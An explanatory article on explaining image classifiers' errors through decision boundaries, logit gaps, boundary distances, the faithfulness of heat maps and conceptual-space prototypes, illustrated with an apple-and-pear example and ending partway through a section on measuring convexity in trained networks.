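# Explaining a classifier's errors by inspecting its learned category boundaries

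## Classifiers, representation spaces and category regions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples that people have labelled. Nobody wrote a trained classifier's rules by hand, so there is no written rule to look up when it makes a mistake. One family of techniques in explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the outputs of such programs, treats categories as regions of a space and explains a mistake by where the input lies relative to the boundaries between them.

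The geometry follows from the usual design of a classifier, which *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits into three steps. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called its representation. A head then turns the representation into one raw score per category, called a logit. The head is usually linear, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, plus a constant. Finally, a formula rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier's answer is the category with the highest logit. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on graph paper, and a longer list is a point in a space with more dimensions, called the representation space.

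### An apple, a pear and the line between them

Suppose that a classifier sorts photographs of fruit into apples and pears, and that its encoder produces only two numbers: roundness, and taper towards the stem. A typical apple lies at (0.9, 0.1) and a typical pear at (0.4, 0.8). With two categories the head's answer depends only on the difference between the two logits, because adding the same amount to both leaves the winner unchanged. Call the apple logit minus the pear logit the logit gap, and let it be

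gap = 4 × roundness − 3 × taper − 1.

A positive gap means apple and a negative gap means pear. Suppose someone photographs a pear from below. The broad, nearly circular end hides most of the neck, and the encoder places the picture at (0.8, 0.4).

| Photograph | Roundness | Taper | Logit gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apple | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | apple |
| Typical pear | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.8 | pear |
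| Pear from below | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | apple |

So the classifier labels this pear an apple, but not with great confidence, since a gap of 1.0 between the two categories' scores gives apple a probability of about 73%.

A category's decision region is the set of points that a classifier assigns to that category. Some cognitive scientists think that human categories are also regions, gathered around typical members. The decision boundary is the set of points where two categories tie for the highest score. In the fruit example, it is the straight line from (0.25, 0) to (1, 1), with the apple region on the rounder, less tapered side. A misclassified item is a point that lies in the region of the wrong category. The pear at (0.8, 0.4) is misclassified even though the arithmetic is correct. An actual apple at the same point would get the same gap of 1.0 and be classified correctly. The pear is an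 error because of its true label, which is not represented in the space.

Liang and colleagues describe the boundary between more than two categories as a union of pieces, one for each pair of categories. Each piece consists of the points where that pair ties for the highest score. If the classifier also had a quince category, apple and pear could tie at points where quince scored higher, and those points would lie inside the quince region, not on a boundary. Each piece involves only two categories, so a single logit gap still describes it.

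The boundary can also be drawn in input space, whose coordinates are pixels. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between two categories as the set of images for which the two categories' logits are equal. A linear head makes each piece of the boundary flat in representation space, but the encoder bends it in pixel space. At every boundary point they examined, the surface curved towards the original image in some directions and away from it in others. Two photographs can be close in pixel space and far apart in representation space, or the reverse, so a distance to the boundary means little unless we know which space it was measured in.

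The fruit example is unrealistic because it has only two coordinates, and both have names. Real representations commonly have hundreds or thousands. For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The network's last image-processing layer produces 50,176 numbers, which the next layer reduces to 4,096. Training rewards correct answers but does not tie coordinates to words people use, so most coordinates have no name. Roundness might be spread over hundreds of coordinates, or not represented at all. One can therefore compute the logit gap exactly without knowing what the coordinates used to compute it represent.

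### Three questions about one error

There are at least three correct explanations of why the classifier called the pear an apple, and each answers a different question. The input fell in the apple region by a margin of 1.0. It fell there because a pear seen from below looks round and barely tapers. The region may extend that far because the training photographs included no pears from below, so nothing in training pushed the boundary back from that part of the space.

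The questions require different evidence. Running the classifier once and subtracting one logit from the other gives the margin. Finding the responsible property requires a comparison or an intervention, such as raising the taper and seeing how the margin changes. Explaining why the apple region reaches (0.8, 0.4) requires the training data, or a second classifier trained on different data, because the boundary's position results from training and can't be explained from this photograph alone. The remedies also differ. Identifying the property lets someone photograph the fruit from the side, and learning why the region extends so far lets them add the missing pears to the training set.

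*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides existing methods in a similar way. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by their effect on the output, data attribution scores the training examples, and component attribution scores pieces of the model, such as single neurons. Feature attribution roughly matches the question about properties, and data attribution roughly matches the question about the region's extent. All three produce a list of scores for one output, which probably makes them easier to confuse.

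The most common explanation of an image classifier's output is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered. A heat map that highlights the base of the pear applies only to this photograph. People often take it to mean that the classifier has learned that a round base means apple, but that is a claim about the whole category region and needs evidence from many other fruits.

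The question about properties comes in more than one form. According to Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, there is no consensus on whether a heat map should answer "Why Husky?" or the contrastive question "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". If a shiny skin adds 2 to both the apple logit and the pear logit, it helps explain why apple scored so high but not why apple beat pear. Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, count both forms among the standard questions that people ask about a classifier's answer, along with which other inputs get the same answer. The contrastive form is usually the one that matters for an error, because the classifier scored a wrong category above the right one. The gap between those two logits is contrastive by definition.

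### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A faithful explanation names what in the model produced the output, so changing the named factor changes the output as stated. The explanation "the classifier called it an apple because the taper was so low" passes this test, because raising the taper from 0.4 to the typical pear's 0.8 while keeping the roundness fixed lowers the gap from 1.0 to −0.2, which changes the answer to pear. The explanation "because the skin was red" fails, although many people would have accepted it. Neither coordinate measures colour, so repainting the fruit leaves the gap at 1.0 as long as its roundness and taper stay the same.

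That acceptance is plausibility, meaning that the explanation sounds right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could recognise the model's real reasons on sight would not need the explanation. This matters particularly for errors, because if a classifier went wrong for a strange reason, a faithful explanation will sound strange, and a test that rewards sensible-sounding explanations will give it a low score. They also thought that complete faithfulness was probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, so they proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

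Agreement with the model's answers is not enough either. Müller and colleagues point out that one can fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to reproduce a classifier's outputs without having any reason to think the classifier works that way inside.

Classifiers that explain their decisions by parts can give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Such a model identifies a bird by comparing its head, wing and other parts with typical parts of each species, much as a birdwatcher might, and reports how much evidence each part supplied. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested these reports by painting over a part with the picture's average colour. If the evidence came from the wing, it should disappear when the wing is covered. In five existing models, between 66% and 86% of the evidence remained. The cause was self-attention, which mixes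 information across the whole picture, so the numbers stored at the wing's position also carry evidence from the rest of the bird. The reported contributions also poorly predicted the effect of removing a part. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects was at most 0.34, where 1 would mean that they put the parts in the same order. It was 0.94 in the paper's own model, which processes each part separately.

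Painting over a wing gives the network an unusual image, so the paint itself might have affected the results, but Tomczyk and colleagues got broadly similar results with blur and with noise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by altering the network instead of the image. They cut the connections through which the bottom 24% of the image could affect the answer, then showed the network pictures with one animal in that strip and another above it. Seven of the eight heat-map methods they tried still highlighted the strip. For Grad-CAM, one of the most popular, the strip held on average about 22% of the map's total magnitude. Viewers could not have detected the fault from the map, because the highlighted strip contained an animal.

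Training can make a classifier's heat maps more plausible without making them consistently more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, added a training objective that makes a brain-scan classifier's heat maps more consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The hottest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. But of three standard measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used only one dataset and one network, but earlier work had shown that parts of these scans outside the tumour reveal the tumour's type. A map centred on the tumour might therefore look medically sensible but misrepresent what the classifier relies on.

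A third property is usefulness, which means that an explanation helps someone predict or repair the model. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with a hypothetical heat map over text. The map highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Readers would soon learn when to distrust the model and would do better at their task, even though the map has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

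Not everyone separates the terms this way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a work on language models, defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition is easy to test, but it makes faithfulness depend on the observer. As Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) remark in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a complete list of a network's weights would be entirely faithful, yet no human reader could predict anything from it.

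Colin and colleagues tested directly whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures alongside the classifier's answers, and some of them also saw heat maps. All then had to predict its answers to new pictures without heat maps. On a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the best heat maps helped a good deal, scoring 1.34, where 1 means no better than having no explanation. On a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none of the six methods scored above 1. The usual faithfulness measures did not predict which heat maps would help. A pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues provides weak evidence that faithful explanations can help, since it had only 33 participants. They correctly predicted the decisions of the team's model 51.5% of the time, compared with 33% to 47% for three other methods.

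*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that the failures occur because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for, so it adds little when the categories look alike in the highlighted area. The picture of the pear from below is an example. A bright patch over the pear's base could mean that the classifier used the round outline, the missing neck or the colour of the skin.

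## Measuring which boundary an input crossed and by how much

The pear photographed from below lies in the apple region with a logit gap of 1.0, but the gap alone doesn't show how far past the boundary it is. Doubling every weight and constant in the head would raise the gap to 2.0, and the probability of apple from 73% to 88%, without moving the boundary. The distance to the boundary is unaffected by this scaling. It measures how far the representation would have to move before the answer changed, and the shortest path to the boundary also shows which coordinates would have to change.

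### The distance to a flat boundary

In the fruit example, the gap weights roundness by 4 and taper by −3. Together these numbers form a weight vector, an arrow pointing in the direction in which the gap rises fastest. Moving the representation one unit against the arrow lowers the gap by the arrow's length, and a move of the same size in any other direction lowers it by less. So the shortest way to bring the gap to zero is to move straight against the arrow, over a distance of

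distance = logit gap ÷ length of the weight vector.

The length of (4, −3) is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the pear lies 1.0 ÷ 5 = 0.2 from the boundary. The shortest move to the boundary lowers roundness by 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16 and raises taper by 0.2 × 3/5 = 0.12, ending at (0.64, 0.52), where the gap is 2.56 − 1.56 − 1 = 0. For comparison, the typical apple lies 0.46 from the boundary, and the typical pear lies 0.36 from it on the other side.

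The same formula works for any pair of categories, as *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) sets out for image networks. The weight vector is then one category's weights minus the other's. Its length differs between pairs, so the category with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the apple logit also beats a quince logit by 1.5, and the weight vector for that pair has length 10. The quince boundary is then only 0.15 away, even though pear is still the runner-up.

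The relevant boundary for explaining an error is usually the one between the assigned category and the true one, even if another is nearer. But if a classifier with three or more categories labels a pear as an apple, the nearest point where apple and pear score equally may lie inside a third category's region, so the distance to that point is only a lower bound on the distance to the pear region.

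### Splitting the gap into contributions

The gap is a sum, so we can also see how much each coordinate adds to it. For the pear seen from below, roundness contributes 4 × 0.8 = +3.2, taper contributes −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, and the constant contributes −1. Roundness favours apple, and the small amount of taper the encoder detected favours pear.

This split implicitly compares the photograph with an imaginary fruit with no roundness or taper. Compared with the typical pear instead, the pear from below is rounder by 0.4, which adds 1.6 to the gap, and less tapered by 0.4, which adds another 1.2. The total of 2.8 is the difference between this pear's gap of 1.0 and the typical pear's −1.8. Taper now counts in favour of apple, although the classifier and the photograph are the same.

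Both splits are arithmetically correct, but the second is probably more useful for explaining an error. Someone who asks why the classifier missed this pear wants to know how that pear differs from the ones the classifier gets right. A list of contributions should therefore always include its point of comparison.

### Working back to earlier layers

The distance formula is exact only for the representation the head receives. In an earlier layer or in the pixels, the gap isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates, but near any given point it is usually nearly one. The gradient of the gap can therefore replace the weight vector, since it gives the gap's rate of change with respect to each coordinate. Dividing the gap by the gradient's length estimates the distance.

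The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. Because the gradient may change along the way, DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes that alter a classifier's answer, works in steps. It moves the input to where the boundary would be if the gap were linear, computes the gradient again there, and repeats this until the answer changes (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*). The total movement is an upper bound on the true distance, since a shorter route may exist in another direction.

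Extending the fruit example shows how that can happen. Suppose that an earlier layer holds the roundness, 0.8, and a measure of how much neck is in view, 0.1. With the rest of the photograph fixed, the taper stays at 0.4 until the neck measure exceeds 0.2, and then rises by 3 for each further unit. At the pear's position, slightly more neck doesn't change the taper, so the gradient with respect to the neck measure is zero. The gradient-based estimate therefore uses only roundness and places the boundary 0.25 away, at a roundness of 0.55. That is a real boundary point, so DeepFool would stop there. But a nearer one lies about 0.19 away, at a roundness of 0.72 and a neck measure of 0.28. The estimate was too long and left out the neck measure, which changes more than roundness on the way to the nearer point.

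*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) describes a way to find a boundary point without gradients. The method takes two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary and repeatedly halves the line between them, keeping the half whose ends are classified differently. The search stops when the two categories' probabilities are almost equal, and fails if a midpoint falls in a third category. Between the pear from below and the typical pear, the first midpoint, (0.6, 0.6), is classified as a pear and the next, (0.7, 0.5), as an apple. The search closes in on (0.657, 0.543), which is 0.202 from the starting pear. This is close to the minimum distance of 0.2 only because the typical pear happens to lie in nearly the direction of the nearest boundary point.

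### Tracing the boundary exactly

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so every logit is an exact weighted sum of the pixels. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and crossing a side switches a unit.

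The neck example has two polytopes. Below a neck measure of 0.2 the gap is 4 × roundness − 2.2, and above it the gap is 4 × roundness − 9 × neck − 0.4. The decision boundary is a straight line within each polytope and bends where they meet. The gradient estimate is certain to be exact when every point within the estimated distance of the input lies in the same polytope as the input. The pear fails this condition because a circle of radius 0.25 around it crosses into the second polytope, which contains the nearer boundary point.

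In principle, one could trace the complete boundary by visiting every polytope and finding where the gap is zero, but the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that in fully connected ReLU networks of any size, a polytope has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has input dimensions. For digit images with 784 pixels, that average is at most 1,568. So it may be feasible to examine the polytopes around one input, but computing the full arrangement remains intractable for most networks.

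Exact methods therefore restrict the space they search. SplineCam (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) works on a flat two-dimensional slice through input space, such as the plane through three photographs. The first layer's units cut the slice into polygons along straight lines. Within each polygon the second layer's units are also linear, so the program can draw their lines too, and it continues layer by layer. Finally, it draws the line where the gap is zero in each polygon, which gives the decision boundary without any sampling. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions for a one-layer network with 8 million weights, and about 7 minutes to find 1,000 for VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights.

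Humayun and colleagues applied the method to a small digit classifier that had misclassified a 3 as a 2. They generated images that lay exactly on the boundary between the two categories, and some were clearly 3s. This suggests that the 2 region extends too far in that part of the slice, which one could not learn from the misclassified digit alone. However, a slice contains only mixtures of the images that define it, and the boundary may come much closer to the digit in a direction outside the slice. A distance measured within the slice is therefore only an upper bound on the digit's distance to the boundary.

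Another exact approach follows the boundary itself. According to *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023), an earlier method for three-dimensional shapes starts on one flat face of the surface and moves to the next by switching the unit that forms their shared edge, but how to extend the method to more dimensions was unclear. The survey *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) likewise left efficiently extending SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

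AffineLens, by Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), is not restricted to two dimensions. It starts with the polytope around one input, uses linear programming to find which sides border another polytope, and continues until it has visited every polytope within chosen limits. In the worst case, dividing one polytope along the next layer's units takes about wⁿ⁺¹ linear programs, where w is that layer's width and n is the number of inputs. With 100 units, that is about a million for two inputs and about 10²² for ten. The program must repeat this for every polytope the earlier layers produced. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), instead divides the space only where a particular question requires it. Its program returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it reaches its computation limit, "unknown". This design seems more practical for explaining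 a single error, since most of the space is irrelevant to the pear.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Knowing a region around the input in which the classifier always gives the same answer may be enough to understand an error, even without the boundary's exact shape. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, use logic to compute such regions. A space explanation is a formula for which the classifier is guaranteed to assign every point that satisfies it to the same category. For the fruit classifier, "roundness is at least 0.7 and taper is at most 0.5" is a space explanation of apple, because the gap never falls below 0.3 there. So is "4 × roundness − 3 × taper is greater than 1", which covers the whole apple region. Earlier logic-based methods could produce only formulas like the first, which limit each property separately, and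 not ones like the second, which express a trade-off between properties.

The method gives a solver a description of the network, the exact input and the false statement that the network's answer is not apple. The solver proves that these can't all be true, using only some facts about the input. From this proof, Craig interpolation derives a more general condition that the original input also meets. The network is guaranteed to answer apple for every input that meets this condition, including inputs that appear in no dataset.

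Labbaf and colleagues tested this on small networks. A heart-attack classifier with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units took about 0.04 seconds per explanation, and a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units took about 10 seconds. But the explanations were long, typically about 50 inequalities for a patient and 209 for a digit. Thorough simplification could reduce the 50 to about 4, but it took 17 seconds. For full explanations of digits, even lighter simplification exceeded the two-hour limit in every setting that had generalised beyond the original image. Running time also rose steeply as the networks grew from one hidden layer to four, and the tool does not yet handle convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use.

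A space explanation of the misclassified pear would prove that the classifier labels a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs as apples, but it would not show that the label is wrong. Labbaf and colleagues leave finding the reasons for misclassifications, across clusters of inputs, to future work.

### Whether errors lie close to the boundary

If errors usually lay just beyond the boundary, a short distance to it would be a warning sign. Mickisch and colleagues tested this in 2020 with networks that classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 images at a time and plotted the distances separately for correct and incorrect answers. In both training and test data, the misclassified images were markedly closer to the boundary on average, even though the networks usually gave high probabilities to their answers in both groups. They proposed that training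 pulls the boundary towards misclassified images because it penalises mistakes. In support of this, they found that most images misclassified after one round of training had also been misclassified after the previous round.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, later measured how far correctly classified and misclassified images were from the boundary, defining distance as the largest change to any one pixel value. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the median distance was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. The groups overlapped, but in a pair with one image from each, the misclassified image was closer to the boundary about 83% of the time. Training the network to resist small changes raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005 but did not make the groups easier to tell apart.

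Distance to the boundary is a better warning of errors than the classifier's own probability on some tasks but not others. Yan and Weng compared the two on networks they had trained to keep mistakes near the boundary, setting each threshold to catch 95% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the distance threshold also flagged 14% of the correct answers, while the probability threshold flagged 34%. On ImageNet, distance did worse, flagging 53% of the correct answers compared with 47% for probability. Estimating the distance with a single linear step worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 as a repeated search along the same direction and was about 14 times faster, so rough distances may be enough for detecting errors.

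Misclassified inputs also tend to lie closer to the boundary outside image recognition. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) classified alloys with a support vector machine, whose boundary is flat in its feature space. Each alloy's score is proportional to its distance from that boundary. The median score was 0.745 for misclassified alloys and 1.233 for correctly classified ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times.

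These statements apply to groups of inputs. A small distance doesn't show that a particular answer is wrong, because an input can lie close to the boundary on either side, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. A pear just inside the pear region is classified correctly, even though it may be as close to the boundary as a misclassified pear just outside it.

### How the distance depends on scale

The distance of 0.2 rests on the unstated assumption that one unit of roundness is as large a change as one unit of taper. Suppose an engineer multiplies taper by 10 in the encoder and divides its weight by 10 in the head. The logits and predictions stay the same, but the weight vector becomes (4, −0.3), and the shortest route to the boundary now runs almost entirely along roundness. Rescaling roundness this way instead makes the shortest route run almost entirely along taper. The table lists each crossing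 point converted back to the original units.

| Change to the encoder | Distance in the new units | Roundness at the crossing | Taper at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Taper × 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Roundness × 10 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The nearest crossing can thus give the explanation "it was too round" for one classifier and "it didn't taper enough" for another, even though the two give identical answers to every photograph. Real networks have the same ambiguity. Humayun and colleagues note that multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it doesn't change what the network computes. The scale of a trained network's representation is therefore not evidence of which changes are large or small.

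The distance also depends on how length is measured. If only the largest change to any coordinate counts, as in Yan and Weng's pixel distances, the pear is 1 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.14 from the boundary, and both coordinates change equally. If length is instead the total change across coordinates, the distance is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and only roundness changes.

The logit gap and the contributions of +3.2 and −1.2 are the same on every scale. For a single flat boundary, rescaling multiplies every input's distance by the same factor, so a comparison like the one between the alloys still holds. But rescaling can change which coordinate the shortest route alters and which of several boundaries is nearest.

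One way to justify a scale is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in real data. If the standard deviation among pears is 0.1 for roundness and 0.2 for taper, the nearest crossing is at (0.72, 0.63), about 1.4 standard deviations away. Multiplying taper by 10 would also multiply its standard deviation by 10, so the result would not change. A fuller version accounts for correlations between coordinates, which makes the distance equal to the gap divided by the gap's standard deviation across the data. The method requires a choice of reference data, and for a misclassified pear, other pears seem the natural choice. The distance then measures how far this pear would have to move to cross the boundary, relative to how much pears vary.

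Distance to a boundary can also be measured in pixels, which does not depend on how a network stores its representation. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that distances in the last layer will track pixel distances if the encoder roughly preserves distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. They compared the gap between the two highest logits with the estimated pixel distance in 32 networks trained to resist small changes to the input. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the images in the same order, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. Pixel distance is a reasonable measure of how fragile an answer is, but a small change in pixels need not correspond to any property of the fruit, so the spread among real pears is a better basis for saying what was unusual about this one.

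### When the categories are words

The same calculation applies to classifiers whose categories come from text. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, turns the picture and each caption into a list of numbers and scales each list to length 1. The logit for "a photo of an apple" is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, times a constant. The captions' lists, multiplied by the constant, therefore act as the head's weights, and the weight vector for apple against pear is the difference between two of them. The constant cancels when one divides the gap between the two logits by the length of this vector. Because all the pictures lie on a sphere, the angle to the boundary is a more natural measure than the straight-line distance, and it equals the arcsine of that distance. Rewording a caption moves the boundary without changing the picture's representation.

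A multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, usually has a linear head with one set of weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If it answers "apple", the score gap between "apple" and "pear" at that position again depends on the difference between their two sets of weights. The representation depends on the picture, the question and any words already written, so the distance applies to one prompt. If a category's name consists of several fragments, its score combines several steps, so a single flat boundary no longer separates the two names and the gradient must replace the weight vector.

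## Whether learned categories form convex regions around typical members

An example's distance to a boundary explains more if the categories on either side have a simple shape. Suppose a classifier labels a pear as an apple. If apples fill one compact region around a typical apple, someone can explain the error by pointing out that the pear lay closer to the typical apple than to the typical pear. If the apple region is scattered or bent, that explanation may be false even though the distance to the boundary is correct. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, proposed that human categories have a simple shape, and researchers have since looked for the same shape in trained networks.

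### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, describes a conceptual space as a set of quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight and pitch, by which people judge how similar things are. The closer two points are, the more similar the things they stand for, so the taste of a walnut lies nearer to that of a hazelnut than to that of popcorn. Some dimensions are probably inborn, while others are learned. Small children, for instance, still confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass.

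Gärdenfors and Holmqvist, in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, propose that a natural category is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. They connect this to prototypes, the members that people find most typical. Assigning each point to the category with the nearest prototype divides the space into cells, forming a Voronoi tessellation. With ordinary straight-line distance, the cells are always convex, because the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary.

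In this model the prototype is the average of the examples a person has seen, so each new example shifts the prototype and the boundaries with it. Some categories, such as ducks, vary more than others, such as ostriches. A generalised version of the rule therefore subtracts an allowance from each squared distance, and the allowance is larger for more varied categories. Subtracting it moves the boundaries but keeps them flat.

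Gärdenfors and Holmqvist tested such rules in experiments with drawings of shells, which a program generated from three numbers. They first ran pilot studies to estimate how different people perceived the shells to be, since equal steps in the program's numbers may not look equal. Human judgement thus provides a scale for a conceptual space, but a network's representation space has no such source for its scale.

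Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, built a small example that describes fruit by hue, roundness and sweetness. Hue runs from 0 for purple to 1 for red, roundness is how much of its bounding circle the fruit fills, and sweetness is its relative sugar content. They wrote the ranges by hand and represented the apple category with three overlapping boxes, so that redder apples are also sweeter.

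| Category | Hue | Roundness | Sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 0.50–0.70 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.35–0.45 |
| Apple, greener | 0.50–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.35–0.50 |
| Apple, intermediate | 0.65–0.85 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Apple, redder | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.45–0.60 |

Membership is 1 inside a category's boxes and falls off exponentially outside them. A pear with hue 0.60 and sweetness 0.40 that fills 70% of its bounding circle when seen from below lies inside the greener apple box, so its apple membership is 1. Its roundness exceeds the pear category's range by 0.10. Multiplying that excess by the pear category's weight of 1.25 and sensitivity of 12 gives 1.5, so its pear membership is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The pear category's whole range of hue and sweetness fits inside the greener apple box, so roundness is the only property that can separate a pear from a green apple here, and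 the only possible reason for this mistake.

### The pear between two prototypes

The same interpretation applies to the pear from the earlier sections (roundness 0.8, taper 0.4) if we replace the classifier's head with the nearest-prototype rule. The squared distance to each prototype is the sum of the squared differences in roundness and taper.

| Prototype | From roundness | From taper | Squared distance |
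|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apple (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Typical pear (0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The pear is closer to the apple prototype than to the pear prototype by 0.22. Roundness accounts for 0.15 of that difference and taper for 0.07, so the fruit resembled an apple in both respects, but mainly in roundness. The classifier used no other features. Explaining the error requires no further search because each coordinate is a named feature and each category has a known prototype.

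The error could be corrected in the generalised rule by making the pear's allowance exceed the apple's by more than 0.22. Adding pears seen from below to the training examples would also work, but slowly, because a single average is a poor summary of a category that looks very different from different sides. If all these views lay at (0.8, 0.4) and the other pears still averaged (0.4, 0.8), these views would have to make up more than 44% of all pears before the pear prototype moved close enough.

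### Whether prototypes require convexity

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, disputes Gärdenfors's claim about shape, arguing that prototypes require only a star-shaped region, where every straight line from the prototype to a member stays inside. If a fruit is nearer to the apple prototype than to any other, a circle centred on the fruit and passing through the apple prototype contains no other prototype. Moving the fruit straight towards the apple prototype gives a smaller circle inside the first, so the apple prototype remains the nearest. This shows that the region is star-shaped, but not that it is convex, which would require a fruit halfway between any two apples to be an apple.

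Hernández-Conde finds the other arguments for convexity no stronger. Storing a few prototypes saves memory whatever the shape of the regions. The evidence from perception comes mostly from colour and other sensory qualities and may not apply to other categories.

Weighting is a further problem because multiplying distances has a different effect from subtracting an allowance. Suppose the rule halves every distance to the pear prototype, perhaps because that prototype rests on more examples. The squared distance of 0.32 becomes 0.08, less than 0.10, so the pear from below is now correctly classified. But the boundary has become a circle, with apples inside and pears outside. The points (1.0, 0.45) and (0.48, 0) are both pears, but the point halfway between them is an apple, so lying between two known pears would no longer be a valid reason for calling something a pear.

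Bechberger and Kühnberger accept star-shaped regions for a related reason. Following psychological evidence, they add up the distances from different domains, such as colour and taste, instead of combining them into a straight-line distance. The only convex regions under that measure are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and a single box can't express that redder apples are sweeter. They therefore represent apples with three boxes that share a central region, which serves as the prototype. They present this as a convenience for building AI systems and don't claim that people's categories are star-shaped.

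In 2019 Gärdenfors replied to the criticism by saying that convexity is an empirical law about natural categories. If so, a few non-convex categories would not refute the theory, but someone has to measure how common they are. The generalised Voronoi rule answers part of the objection about weighting, since it allows for categories of different sizes without curving the boundaries. But it can't guarantee convexity if people multiply distances by weights, and geometry alone can't establish whether they do.

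### A classifier built on named dimensions

Galetić and Nottle (2022), in *Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent*, designed a classifier this way from the start. They developed it at Airbus for robots that would work beside people in factories. It describes each object by physical properties, such as size, texture and colour, and by its uses, which are taken from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge.

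For each category, the system rates how typical each of the object's properties is on a scale from 0 to 1. It squares these ratings, takes their weighted average and then the square root, and chooses the category with the highest result. Suppose a new tool rates 0.9 as a drill in both size and texture, but 0 in use, because people use it for riveting. If size and texture each have a weight of 0.2 and use has a weight of 0.6, its score as a drill is √0.324, or 0.57. If its ratings as a riveter are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, that score is √0.7, or 0.84. The system therefore calls it a riveter, and a person can see from the ratings and weights that its use outweighed its size and texture.

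Galetić and Nottle tested the design only in a simulation, which supplied the true values of many properties. They set the weights by hand and reported favourable comments from people at the company, but no error rates. On a real factory floor, other programs would have to recognise the properties from camera images. One of their texture detectors already uses concept vectors, which are directions in a neural network's representation space that stand for properties people can name. If such a detector mistook a scratched surface for a striped one, the scores would show which property led to the wrong category but not why the detector had misread it, because named dimensions make only the last step of a decision readable.

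### Measuring convexity in trained networks

Most classifiers have no named dimensions, but researchers can still measure the shape of their regions. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two scores for this, and a later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025.

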